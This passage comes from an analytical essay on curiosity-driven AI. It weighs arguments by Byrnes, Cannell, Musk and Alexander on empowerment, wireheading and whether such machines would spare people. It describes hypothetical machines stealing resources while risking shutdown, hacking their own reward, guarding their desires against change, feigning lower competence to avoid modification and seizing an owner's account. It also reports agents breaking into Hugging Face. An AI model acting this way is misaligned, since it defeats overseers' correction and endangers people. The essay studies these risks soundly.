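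The example does not specify how the learner gets its tools. It might earn the money for them in twelve months, or steal them in three months with a 10 percent chance that its owners catch it and switch it off for good. With γ = 0.95, theft is worth about 43 percent more than honest work. With γ = 0.99, honest work is worth slightly more, because the learner has more future reward to lose and waiting matters less to it. A far-sighted learner would therefore value resources more but take fewer risks to get them. The curiosity reward does not penalize theft, so only the risk of being caught and switched off counts against it.

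These numbers are invented and describe an ideal planner. They give a reason, missing from the power-seeking theorem, for a learner with fading rewards to seek particular resources. Whether a real brain-like learner would act on that reason depends on whether tools have led it to discoveries before. If they haven't, its value function may rate six dull months as bad.

### Byrnes and Cannell on the wish for control

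Byrnes thinks a curious machine would come to want control by working out what it needs in order to learn. He has debated this at length with Jacob Cannell, who runs a startup and writes about neuroscience and AI in his free time. Cannell thinks the desire for control is part of the basic drive.

They disagree about empowerment. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* defines it as the information capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later senses, and proposes it as a nearly universal measure, so that designers don't have to invent a new reward for every task. In the simplest case, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different outcomes the agent can reliably bring about. An agent with four buttons that each open a different door has 2 bits of empowerment. It has 0 bits if all four buttons open the same door, or if each opens a door at random.

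In comments that Byrnes included in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Cannell argues that infants' brains learn from a mixture of prediction, curiosity and empowerment. A baby that seeks control over whatever affects it first learns to move its own limbs. Then it discovers that its parents' beliefs and moods greatly affect its life, and it tries to influence those too. On this view, people need no separate drive for social status. Cannell also describes a family cat that learned to run for the table or the couch when playing a chasing game with the dog, because being pinned to the floor would leave it few options.

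Byrnes replies that a beginner cannot calculate what will empower it. For example, a set of lock picks in your pocket might help if you get locked out in a city, but it is useless weight on a mountain and looks bad if the police search you. You have to know a lot about your day to decide whether to carry it, and a newborn knows nothing about its future. Byrnes thinks evolution instead gave animals many specific drives, such as a fear of heights, which together approximate a wish for power. People learn the rest, as when Byrnes came to like having money because he had used it to get other things he likes.

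Cannell answers that a baby's estimates do not have to be right about the distant future. They depend on what the baby knows so far, which is why it starts with its limbs. The experiments by Gruaz and colleagues give Byrnes some support, since their agent with an empowerment reward explored badly until the researchers gave it a complete map. But the researchers used a simple form of empowerment, and Cannell proposes combining empowerment with curiosity.

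The two accounts would lead a machine to behave differently once it had nearly everything it needed. If control is only a means to discovery, the machine has no reason to acquire a second telescope that it would never use. It would still benefit from having more options if control brings reward directly, even when nothing is left to learn. The difference may be smaller in practice, because a machine that had found control useful for years could assign it a high value in its value function and keep seeking it out of habit.

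A recent theorem suggests a limit on how far the two drives can go together. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) reports on a talk in which the researcher David Abel treated plasticity, or how much an agent's observations affect its actions, as the mirror image of empowerment. Abel proved that no agent can have the maximum of both. For example, a person who dictated every letter he received would have complete control of his mail but learn nothing from it. A curious machine therefore has some reason to leave parts of the world outside its control, so that they can still surprise it. But the theorem rules out only having the maximum of both, so a machine could control all the world's laboratories and still be surprised by the results.

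Despite this dispute, Byrnes and Cannell agree that neither curiosity nor empowerment would be a safe drive on its own. Cannell considers some mixture of the two necessary and sufficient for a powerful machine, but expects that machine to be misaligned. Cannell would therefore use the mixture only to get learning started. Byrnes thinks curiosity makes misalignment worse, because a machine may satisfy it at the expense of things people care about.

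They also discussed a machine rewarded both for curiosity and for increases in its owner's bank balance. Byrnes thinks there is a good chance somebody would build it. Cannell calls the idea obviously disastrous. Once the machine was more capable than people, its best plan would be to take control of the account, and the owner would then be irrelevant at best.

### Tampering with one's own curiosity

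A learner made of software could also acquire better tools by rewriting itself. Herrmann and Schmidhuber present their work on interestingness as an answer to one of the bottlenecks in building machines that repeatedly improve themselves. A learner that became a better predictor would earn curiosity reward by understanding more, but a learner can also increase many kinds of curiosity reward by making itself worse.

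The simplest way for the learner to increase its reward by modifying itself is to forget where it has been. With the count-based bonus from the earlier example, a learner that spends 100 steps in one room earns about 18.6. If it erases its visit counts after every ten steps, it earns about 50.2, as much as it would from spending ten steps in each of ten rooms. If it erases them after every step, it earns 100. It would never have to leave the room, and it would need no resources except whatever keeps it running.

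A machine gains less by forgetting when its reward is learning progress. Suppose learning a puzzle reduces the machine's error from 0.8 to 0.1, for a total reward of 0.7. If the machine then erases what it learned, its error returns to 0.8, and a program that counts changes in both directions gives it a reward of -0.7. Relearning the puzzle only cancels this loss. However, the machine can still gain reward by forgetting and relearning if the program replaces negative rewards with zero, as some programs do, or if the erasure happens while the program is not measuring.

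A learner could also increase its reward by weakening its predictor. With a prediction-error reward, the puzzle normally yields at most 1.6 in total. If the learner stops its predictor from learning, every attempt yields 0.8, so a hundred attempts yield 80. With a reward for disagreement among five models, the learner needs to damage only one. If four models correctly predict that a ball will stop after 10 metres and the damaged one always predicts 0, the variance stays at 16.

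These changes would hurt a machine that used the same predictor to plan, because it would no longer be able to predict the results of its actions. Random network distillation lacks this protection because its predictor network only measures novelty. A learner could regularly reset that network, so that everything registered as new again, and still plan as well as before.

Schmidhuber's compression reward resists forgetting better than most because it depends on the learner's whole history, which the learner stores, according to *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention*. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, pointed out another weakness when Schmidhuber presented the idea at a conference in 2009. He suggested that the reward would motivate a machine to build devices that encrypt a very regular stream of ones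 and zeros and then reveal the key.

Suppose such a device outputs a million encrypted zeros. The learner cannot see any pattern, so it needs a million bits to store the output. Then the device reveals a 256-bit key. If the decryption rule takes another 1,000 bits, the learner can now store the whole stream in 1,256 bits, and its reward is 998,744. In the earlier example, discovering that the tides follow the moon earned 5,500. The device can then repeat the process with a new key.

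The device has to be outside the learner's memory, because a learner that had chosen the key and remembered it could have compressed the stream from the beginning. The learner must also lack the computing power to break it. Schmidhuber defines interestingness for an observer with limited computing power, and an unlimited one would find the short description immediately and earn nothing for the key. Rewarding information gain would limit the damage, since a learner that knew how the device worked would be ignorant only of the key and could gain at most 256 bits from it. But no formula for a practical learner solves the general problem, which is that the learner can help create the ignorance it is then rewarded for removing.

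### Whether a learner would want to cheat

Each of these tricks would bring in a lot of reward. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) conclude that reward is the wrong goal for a very intelligent agent. An agent that maximises a reward signal has an incentive to get the signal through a shortcut, which researchers call wireheading. Everitt and Hutter propose an agent that treats its rewards as evidence about what is valuable, rather than as valuable in themselves.

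A brain-like learner might already be partly like this, because it chooses plans with its value function. Byrnes argues this in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based RL AGI* with the example of someone who loves the moon and hears that a supervillain is about to blow it up. That person would not alter his own mind to believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to the ceiling, because he judges the plan by what he values now, and the real moon would still be gone. Similarly, a machine that wants to know how cells divide would see erasing its memory as a loss, however much reward it would get for learning the subject again. An ideal knowledge-seeking agent avoids the delusion box for a related reason, but its goal is fixed by definition, whereas a brain-like learner must first acquire the right desire.

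One reader answered Byrnes that people fail to refuse addictive drugs all the time. Those who do refuse usually know the effects from others who have taken them. Rats have no such warning. In experiments where rats could press a lever to stimulate their own brains, they crossed an electrified grid to reach it, lost interest in food, water and sleep, and eventually died.

A learner is probably more likely to erase its own memory for curiosity reward if it has already experienced the result. A machine that had never lost its memory might judge the plan by its likely results and reject it. But if a hardware fault once wiped part of its memory, the machine might get a lot of curiosity reward over the following week as familiar things became new again. Temporal-difference learning would then raise the value it assigns to whatever led up to the fault. After a few such accidents, the machine might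 look for ways to cause one, even without understanding why the reward rose.

### Too much shaping and too little

More training may not help. In Byrnes's picture, learning makes the value function match the reward function more and more closely, including where the reward function is wrong. With enough experience, a machine rewarded for encrypted zeros would probably come to like them. An obvious response is to stop updating the machine's desires while it still wants to understand things and has not yet discovered the tricks. Its world model would keep updating, so it could continue to learn facts.

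Byrnes thinks stopping after a fixed time is too crude because it assumes the machine learns the intended desire before the flawed one. He doubts this holds for honesty, since a penalty for lying would probably teach "don't get caught" before "don't mislead people". The same could happen with curiosity. A machine registers surprise at once but needs time to understand something, so it could develop a desire for surprise before a desire for understanding.

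The learner's interests would also depend on the order of its experiences. If it met number puzzles before living things, and its builders then froze its desires, it might care about number puzzles permanently. Byrnes calls this a minor danger and worries more about concepts that become unclear as the learner finds out more. For example, a machine might value "understanding the ocean", which at first meant that it could both predict the currents and explain them. Later it might have to choose between a program that predicts them perfectly but that nobody can explain, and a simple theory that is often wrong. A person would think about both options and how they felt about each. A machine with frozen desires would get no further reward to guide it, so its choice might be close to arbitrary.

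The machine itself might also freeze its desires. Byrnes compares it to a man who has spent years working for nuclear disarmament and refuses a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is, because he wants disarmament to succeed. A machine with plans for the distant future would have a similar reason to protect its present desires. It could do this by changing its own learning rates or by building a successor that doesn't learn new ones. It could also avoid experiences that might change what it wants, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes.

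Curiosity would make that last method hard to keep up, because it rewards the machine for new experiences, which are exactly what the machine would have to avoid. The machine might therefore have less stable desires than other machines, or a stronger reason to protect them by editing its code. Byrnes considers this kind of self-protection a very strong default but not a certainty, since people often welcome changes in their desires as they grow older. He describes the choice between too much shaping and too little as "pick your poison" and offers no solution.

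### Switching curiosity off

Builders could try to avoid these problems by removing the curiosity drive once the machine was competent, instead of only letting the bonus shrink during training. Byrnes thinks this is plausible and compares curiosity to protecting the queen in chess. AlphaZero learned to protect its queen from a reward for winning alone, though a beginner might seem to need a special drive for it. People can also look for information without curiosity. Byrnes has read extremely boring books because he expected them to help him do something he wanted to do.

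Soares argues that a machine can pursue both survival and discovery solely as means to other goals. A robot that has to fetch coffee can reject every plan that involves walking in front of a truck, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were destroyed. It doesn't need to fear death to work this out. Likewise, a machine with a difficult goal would have to notice when something surprised it and investigate until it had an explanation, but it could do this without valuing discovery for its own sake.

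The same test can have different values under the two kinds of information seeking. Suppose a machine must choose between two solar cell designs. One is worth 100 for certain, and the other is worth 150 or nothing with equal probability, for an average of 75. Without a test, the machine chooses the safe design and gets 100. If a test reveals the value of the risky design before the machine chooses, it can expect 0.5 · 150 + 0.5 · 100 = 125, so the test is worth 25. Once the choice is final, the test is worth nothing for this decision. A curiosity reward based on information gain would be 1 bit whether the test came before or after the choice, and it would also be 1 bit for finding out how a fair coin hidden under a cup had landed.

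Seeking information as a means to another goal can still cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have wanted mainly to understand how an automated scorer worked, not to steal answers, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator. Nobody has established what in their training produced this motive. METR wants companies to investigate such questions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

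One reader doubted that builders could do without the drive, and replied to Soares that a superintelligent machine could plan how to explore usefully, but that it must first become superintelligent, and curiosity is a very effective way to get there. Byrnes accepts this argument for having the drive early. Another reader went further than Soares and doubted that machines need the drive even at that early stage. A kitten has to play because it cannot inherit an adult cat's skills, whereas a robot cat could receive a copy of a trained network and practise for a few seconds. A large fleet of robots that pooled their experience might explore well enough if each one acted partly at random. That solution would not work for a single machine that starts with no knowledge, as a brain-like learner would.

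A critic of Byrnes worried instead that a machine without curiosity might overlook something important, such as a fire hose in a burning building. Byrnes answered that if it were obvious to us that the machine should look around, it would also be obvious to a sufficiently intelligent machine, which would then do so. This answer is reasonable when the machine knows roughly what it is missing, but less convincing for discoveries that nobody could have expected to be useful, which a curious machine would sometimes make by accident.

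### The wants that remain

The machine keeps the wants that the reward has produced even after the reward is switched off. Its liking for microscope work would fade only after many unrewarded sessions, like its liking for locked doors. A plan it has never carried out, such as building an enormous telescope, gets no direct correction until the machine has tried it. If the builders freeze the value function when they switch off the reward, to stop the machine from learning to cheat, its old interests do not change.

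Experience with the task reward would gradually replace some of these interests. The desires for money, tools and control could last longest because they would still be useful for the task. A machine that had learned to gather equipment to make discoveries could keep gathering it to make better solar cells, and its builders would see little change in its behavior.

In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used human appetites to show how a want can stop leading to what it once did. Our ancestors' taste for sweet and fatty food led them to eat healthily because of what was available. Now that technology has produced Oreos and Doritos, the same taste leads people to eat food that is bad for them. A machine's drive for discovery could change in a similar way. The machine might develop a taste for things that once came with learning, such as large collections of data, and might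 later be able to produce them in huge quantities without learning anything.

Timing is also a problem, because builders can safely remove curiosity only once the machine is intelligent enough to seek information as a means to other goals. A machine that intelligent could also foresee that it would later care less about the questions it is working on, and it might object, as the disarmament campaigner objects to the drug. If it expected its builders to wait until it seemed competent, it could try to seem less competent than it was. People sometimes accept such changes because they trust whoever proposes them or want that person's approval, but a machine without social drives would start with neither reason.

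## Whether a curious machine would care about people

A machine that wanted laboratories and tools would have to get them in a world full of people. What happened to those people would depend on whether the machine paid attention to them, kept them alive, and cared how they fared. Each of these is possible without the others. Biologists pay close attention to fruit flies and kill them by the thousand. Most of us ignore the ants in a forest, and they live. A laboratory may keep a colony of mice going for decades for its experiments while the mice live badly.

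### Musk's argument

Elon Musk has made the best-known case that curiosity would protect humanity. In April 2023, he said that an AI trying to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe people out "because we are an interesting part of the universe", according to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*. Three months later, he presented his new company, xAI, in an online discussion. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted it to build a general AI whose main purpose was to understand the universe. He also said that a "maximally curious" AI would favour humanity because humanity is more interesting than no humanity, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into the machine, which would require someone to decide whose morality to use.

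Musk gave the fullest version of his argument in a February 2026 interview with Patel. He argued that nobody can understand the universe without existing, so a machine that aims to understand it would want intelligence to survive and spread. It would also want to know what becomes of humanity. If it got rid of people, it would gain a few more robots or solar cells, much like the ones it already had, but lose everything it could have learned from watching humanity develop.

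By Musk's own figures, keeping people might take very little of a machine's resources. He estimates that a millionth of the sun's energy could support an economy about 100,000 times as large as Earth's. For a machine working on that scale, humanity's whole present economy would take up about 0.001 percent of its resources. If its discoveries grew in proportion to its resources, it would gain by keeping people as long as they supplied more than 0.001 percent of its curiosity reward.

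The argument is even stronger if the machine doesn't know what it will want to study later. No experiment could repeat human history, so a learner that might have questions about humanity in a thousand years would have reason not to destroy it. Ideal information-seeking agents also avoid actions that would permanently end their learning, though losing humanity would end their learning about only one subject.

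Musk repeated the claim to his biographer, Walter Isaacson, on "The Builders", a podcast Isaacson started to press AI's builders on its dangers (Allen, 2026, *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*). They recorded the conversation in August 2026, and it came out on 20 October (快科技, 2026, *马斯克发出惊人预言*). According to an abridged Chinese translation (虎嗅网, 2026, *马斯克最新访谈*), Musk said a curious system would naturally see human civilisation as a valuable sample of evolution, and that a society living on several planets would contain far more information than a dead universe. He expected such a machine to leave people alone, much as people leave chimpanzees alone in a nature reserve.

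All this suggests that a curious machine would pay attention to people and, less firmly, that it would let them survive. Musk told Patel that he was talking about probabilities, and that he did not expect people to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. He offered little to show that the machine would care how people fared. When Patel asked whether a reserve was the best that people could hope for, Musk answered that he would tell Grok, xAI's chatbot, not to forget to expand human consciousness. That is a second goal, which a machine would not get from curiosity. Chimpanzee reserves are also a doubtful precedent, because many people who support them feel for the chimpanzees, while a machine without social drives would have only a scientific reason to protect people.

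The figures also apply only after the machine has expanded into space. Before then, people occupy the land, run the power stations and can switch the machine off. They would be most in its way at the start, when it would have the fewest ways to get resources without taking theirs.

### Schmidhuber's ants

Jürgen Schmidhuber is optimistic for nearly the opposite reason. In a 2017 interview with the consulting firm BCG, he predicted that superintelligent AIs would mostly be interested in other superintelligent AIs. He thinks most beings, from politicians to frogs, are interested in those like themselves, because they share goals and can work together or compete. People are smarter than ants but have not wiped them out, and Schmidhuber says the world's ants still weigh about as much as its people.

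In this forecast, people survive because the machines hardly notice them. Musk's argument depends on the machine finding people interesting, but he has also suggested why it might not. In December 2026, he guessed that aliens might not have contacted us because they find our civilisation too primitive, like travellers who sail past an island of chimpanzees, take a look and move on, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026).

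The ants are a favourable example because they are tiny and need little that we want, yet builders still destroy nests that lie where foundations have to go. Chimpanzees are much more like us, but they need large forests and are endangered. People need farmland, water and electricity, and a curious machine could use all three for more laboratories. Being ignored would protect people only where the machine did not need the same things they do.

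Schmidhuber's forecast also doesn't follow from his theory of curiosity. Compression progress rewards a learner for discovering any new regularity, whether or not the source resembles the learner. Other AIs might well be the richest source of new regularities, since they could change faster than people. But the first curious machine might have no other AIs to study, and people would then be the most complicated minds it could find.

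### Interest without kindness

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Musk in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Alexander would admire an AI that wanted to understand the universe, but thinks curiosity can't be the whole plan for keeping people safe. He notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". He adds that a curious machine might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or might find both interesting and let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group.

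A machine rewarded only for information gain could be rewarded for harming people. Suppose it has two equally likely explanations of why the people in a town help one another: they are fond of each other, or they expect favours in return. Both explanations predict the same behaviour on an ordinary day, so the machine can't learn which is right by watching. If it cut off the town's food, people would keep sharing if they were fond of each other and stop if they expected favours. The machine would gain 1 bit of information from this experiment, and the hunger it caused would not reduce its reward.

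The machine could show some restraint because it wants good data. If it interfered with every town, it could no longer find out how towns behave when left alone, so it would have a reason to leave some undisturbed. This would not benefit the people in the other towns.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz questions whether people would enjoy their lives if an AI arranged them to be as interesting as possible to the AI. Musk's argument gives no reason to think they would, since a war or an epidemic can be more informative than a quiet year.

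### When interest runs out

Alexander's next objection is that a machine would eventually know a lot about human flourishing and want to study something else. He points out that scientists have occasionally set up colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, learned what happened, and then gone back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

How soon this would matter depends on how fast the machine's interest in people fades. Suppose people at first supply 1 percent of its curiosity reward, and maintaining them stops being worthwhile to the machine when they supply less than 0.001 percent. If their share falls by 10 percent a year, it drops below that level after 66 years. If it falls by 1 percent a year, this takes nearly 700 years.

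The share would not necessarily fall to zero. People keep writing books, founding cities and having arguments, and a machine that couldn't predict the results would still have something to learn. Alexander's objection therefore depends on how predictable people would become to a much better mind, which nobody knows. New behavior would not keep the machine curious if it followed patterns the machine had already learned.

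Musk unintentionally illustrated the danger when he told Patel that if our world is a simulation, it had better stay interesting. People stop running simulations that get boring, he said, and whoever runs ours might do the same. A machine with this attitude would keep humanity only as long as it found us interesting.

### Samples and simulations

Even a machine that stayed interested in people might need few living ones, or none. Alexander suggests it could dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles, and then simulate the rest. If cruder simulations took fewer resources, it might use simulations like the citizens of the computer game SimCity, who are little more than a set of preferences about traffic.

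A curious machine could learn general facts about human beings from a sample. If it examines 10,000 people chosen at random to find out how common some trait is, its typical error is at most half a percentage point. Examining the other eight billion people would remove only that error. But the machine couldn't learn from 10,000 people how a world economy behaves, or how a language changes when a hundred million people speak it. For those subjects it would need a large society or a very good simulation of one.

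The machine would have to check a simulation of people against real people for as long as the simulation made mistakes, which would give it a reason to keep them around. Once the simulation predicted people well, they would have little left to teach the machine, so it would lose interest in them at about the time it could do without them.

Musk compared civilisation to a valuable sample, but a machine that valued the sample might keep only a very small one. One writer in a forum discussion thought that curiosity would lead a machine to preserve complex living things, but admitted that this might meet only the weakest standard of safety, which is that at least one human remains alive. The writer added that the machine might not realise people were interesting until it had already destroyed them.

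### Better than rocks

Musk compares humanity with rocks and with rows of identical robots. Patel objected that people might be less interesting than whatever the machine could turn them into. Musk replied that more copies of the same robot would add very little, but Zvi answers that the machine could make the robots different from one another. An agent that maximises something compares all the options it can think of, so humanity would not rank first just because it ranks above a bare planet.

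Alexander asks whether people are more interesting than intelligent lizard-people would be. After a thousand years of studying humans, the machine might prefer the lizards. It might also have an odd idea of what is interesting about us. If fingerprints turned out to be our most complex feature, and a few taste receptors explained our cuisines in a way the machine found boring, it might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge.

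The formulas for curiosity rewards support the worry behind these joking examples. A machine rewarded for prediction error might prefer noise to people, and one rewarded for compression might prefer Yudkowsky's encryption device. For most of the formulas that programmers can use in practice, someone has found something dull that scores very well, and nobody has shown that people would score better.

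Alexander also imagines a machine that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It might empty the solar system, because it could then be certain of every fact about it. Whether this makes sense depends on whether the machine is rewarded for learning or for having few open questions. Suppose ten coins lie under cups, and each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. The machine learns 10 bits if it lifts the cups. If it melts the coins instead, it learns nothing, but no question about heads or tails remains. A reward for learning would lead it to lift the cups, while a reward for having few open questions would lead it to melt the coins if that were quicker.

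Curiosity formulas normally reward learning, so the formula itself would not favor emptying the solar system. The machine's value function might, because discoveries would nearly always coincide with the closing of open questions during training, and the machine could learn to value closing questions. Zvi applies the same idea to Musk's question of where humanity will go, which is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

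Alexander would rather have a machine that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be as curious as possible, then order it to stop if it started cutting people up. An owner who made curiosity the machine's basic goal from the start could not stop it this way.

### Rule 110 and the drive to attend to people

Byrnes is not sure that the machine would even start by studying people, as all these objections grant. He fears that a machine driven only by curiosity might run Rule 110 internally forever. Rule 110 is a program that repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells. At each step, a white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. These two rules produce patterns so intricate that, from a suitable starting row, the program can carry out any calculation that a computer can.

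Some curious machines would not get stuck this way. A machine rewarded for prediction error or information gain would have no reason to continue once it knew the rule, because it could work out each new row exactly and would learn nothing more about the rule. A reward for rarely seen situations is more dangerous, because most rows would be new and the machine could produce them without looking at the outside world. Rewards for learning progress and compression progress fall in between, because the machine might earn them by finding shortcuts, such as recurring shapes whose collisions it could predict without calculating every row. Some mathematicians enjoy spending years on questions of this kind.

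This is why Byrnes would add the drive to attend to people and their speech. He once described curiosity and this drive together as the simplest reward function for a powerful machine, and he thinks the second might be needed only early in training.

Jacob Cannell thinks a learner doesn't need an innate speech detector, though one might speed up learning a little. People talk so much near babies that speech makes up a large part of what a baby hears, and any competent learner would model it. Once it could recognise speech, a learner rewarded for control would then learn to talk, because it would look for movements of its voice that reliably produce the sounds it knows. Cannell also thinks that a reward for control would not draw the learner to Rule 110, a simple cellular automaton that produces complex patterns.

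That last claim seems too strong. If a machine can set 20 cells on a screen and watch Rule 110 update them, it can choose among about a million starting rows, which gives it up to 20 bits of control. People respond far less reliably. In the example by Viteri and colleagues, an agent rewarded for empowerment chose a display with buttons over a lasting fact about its world.

Byrnes and Cannell are also partly talking about different things. A world model learns from whatever reaches the senses, so a machine raised among people would learn about them even if it had no drive to. Byrnes asks what the machine would look at if it had a choice. A baby can't leave the nursery, but a machine in a data centre might be able to choose its own inputs.

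The experiments give both Cannell and Byrnes some support. The agent that Kim and colleagues rewarded for learning progress watched animal-like spheres without any built-in preference for them, as Cannell would expect, but it had nothing as endless as Rule 110 to watch instead. Newborns turn towards faces, as Byrnes would expect, though a bias that was useful enough to evolve may not be indispensable. The drive would be easy to add, so builders don't have to settle the question.

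Curiosity would make the machine attend to people, but not care about them. For example, a machine rewarded for hearing speech would get as much reward from a plea for help as from a joke.

### The burning house

Byrnes illustrates the difference between attention and concern by imagining himself trapped in a burning house while an AI decides whether to save him. The AI cares about his welfare, but it is also very curious about how people behave when they are on fire, so it feels torn.

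The AI in this story already has some concern for people. Suppose it gets a reward of 10 for rescuing someone from a fire and a curiosity reward of 12/√N for watching someone burn for the Nth time. At the first fire, it watches, because 12 is more than 10. At the second, watching is worth only about 8.5, so it carries the victim out. Each new kind of disaster would tempt the machine to watch again, so this kind of curiosity does the most harm when the danger is new.

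Without social drives, the machine would get no reward from the rescue itself. It might still save Byrnes to avoid punishment from its owners, because he could be useful later, or to keep studying him. Each reason would disappear if circumstances changed, for example if the machine no longer depended on its owners.

### The argument from psychopathy

Intelligence can let a machine understand what people value, but it doesn't make the machine want the same things. Byrnes makes this point in reply to people who expect a very intelligent machine to work out for itself that hurting others is wrong. His example is high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he has known well. They can answer questions about honour and justice correctly, but the answers don't move them.

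He explains why with an imaginary conversation in which somebody tells you that you ought to put pebbles in your ears. You ask why, and they answer that your ears have no pebbles in them and should. However many times you ask, the answers can persuade you only if they eventually reach something you already find good or bad in itself. For most people, moral arguments end in appeals to sympathy, fairness or loyalty, which Byrnes thinks matter to us because of innate social drives. He takes no position on whether moral facts exist, but he claims that a mind without any such drive would have no reason to act on them, except as a means to something else, such as winning allies.

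Byrnes cites an account of empathy classes for psychopaths, in which the students mainly learned to fake empathy to manipulate people. Appeals to self-interest, especially the wish to stay out of prison, seem to work better. A machine without social drives might also behave well out of self-interest, but only while people could catch and punish it.

Comparing such a machine to a sociopath can also make it look worse than it would be. Sociopaths have some social drives, and they may want status, admiration or revenge. A machine with no social drives would have no innate desire to be cruel or to dominate people. Its attitude to people would be more like a road builder's attitude to ants, so it could still harm people who were in its way.

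Cannell disagrees about how much has to be innate. He regards most human values as concepts that people learn from their culture, and expects a machine that grows up with human experience to absorb values within the wide human range. He argues that truly alien values would require an alien cultural history. But sociopaths grow up in human cultures too, and a curiosity reward would reward the machine only for learning what kindness is, not for being kind.

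### Putting empathy in

On this point the two men are closer than they sound. Cannell agrees that altruism depends partly on innate circuits, that a machine could be powerful without them, and that builders ought to include something like them. He describes empathy as a mixture in which the learner's estimate of what other people want becomes part of its own basic goal. In the simplest form, the machine would maximise

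own reward + w · (estimate of how well the other person is doing, by that person's standards)

where w is the weight it gives to the other person. Cannell thinks evolution produced this mixture because relatives share genes, and calls it evolved alignment.

In the fire example, if being rescued is worth 100 to Byrnes and watching him burn is worth 12 to the machine, the machine will save him when w is greater than 0.12. But a more capable machine may learn much more from an experiment on people. If the experiment is worth 500 to the machine and harms its victim by 100, w has to be greater than 5 for the machine to refrain. A weight that made the machine kind at first might therefore be too small once it was cleverer. Cannell thinks the hard part of the problem is balancing the drive to learn or gain control against a goal that refers to something in the world model. He suspects that most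 attempts would produce either a weak machine or a powerful one that simply sought power.

The estimate inside the brackets is another difficulty because it depends on the machine's learned model of other minds, which is empty at first and changes throughout its life. Cannell expects empathy to be more fragile than curiosity for this reason, and hard to scale up correctly even for builders who try. Byrnes says that nobody yet knows how to write the code.

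They also disagree about how much there is to copy. Cannell thinks a small set of simple drives would be enough, and that learning would produce the rest. Byrnes leans towards a longer list. For example, he believes the human brainstem has its own detector for eye contact, and that disgust, which also has its own circuitry, plays a part in social feelings. But he allows that two or three circuits might produce most of what matters, and that hundreds of others might add only details.

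In an interview with the magazine Tablet in December 2026, Musk suggested a goal that refers to people directly. An AI could maximise humanity's overall freedom of action, he proposed, according to another translation from 虎嗅网. This resembles empowerment, except that the machine would maximise people's control over the world instead of its own. Unlike curiosity, this goal would give the machine a reason to keep people alive and free. However, counting options doesn't show which ones matter. A prisoner who can choose among 20 colours for the lamp in his cell has 4.3 bits of control over it, while a door that he can open or leave shut adds only 1 bit.

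Even a working design for empathy would help only if builders used it. Cannell regrets that some researchers don't seem to care about including it. Byrnes expects most researchers to want it, but worries that they won't know how to build it, and that some will leave it out just to see what happens.
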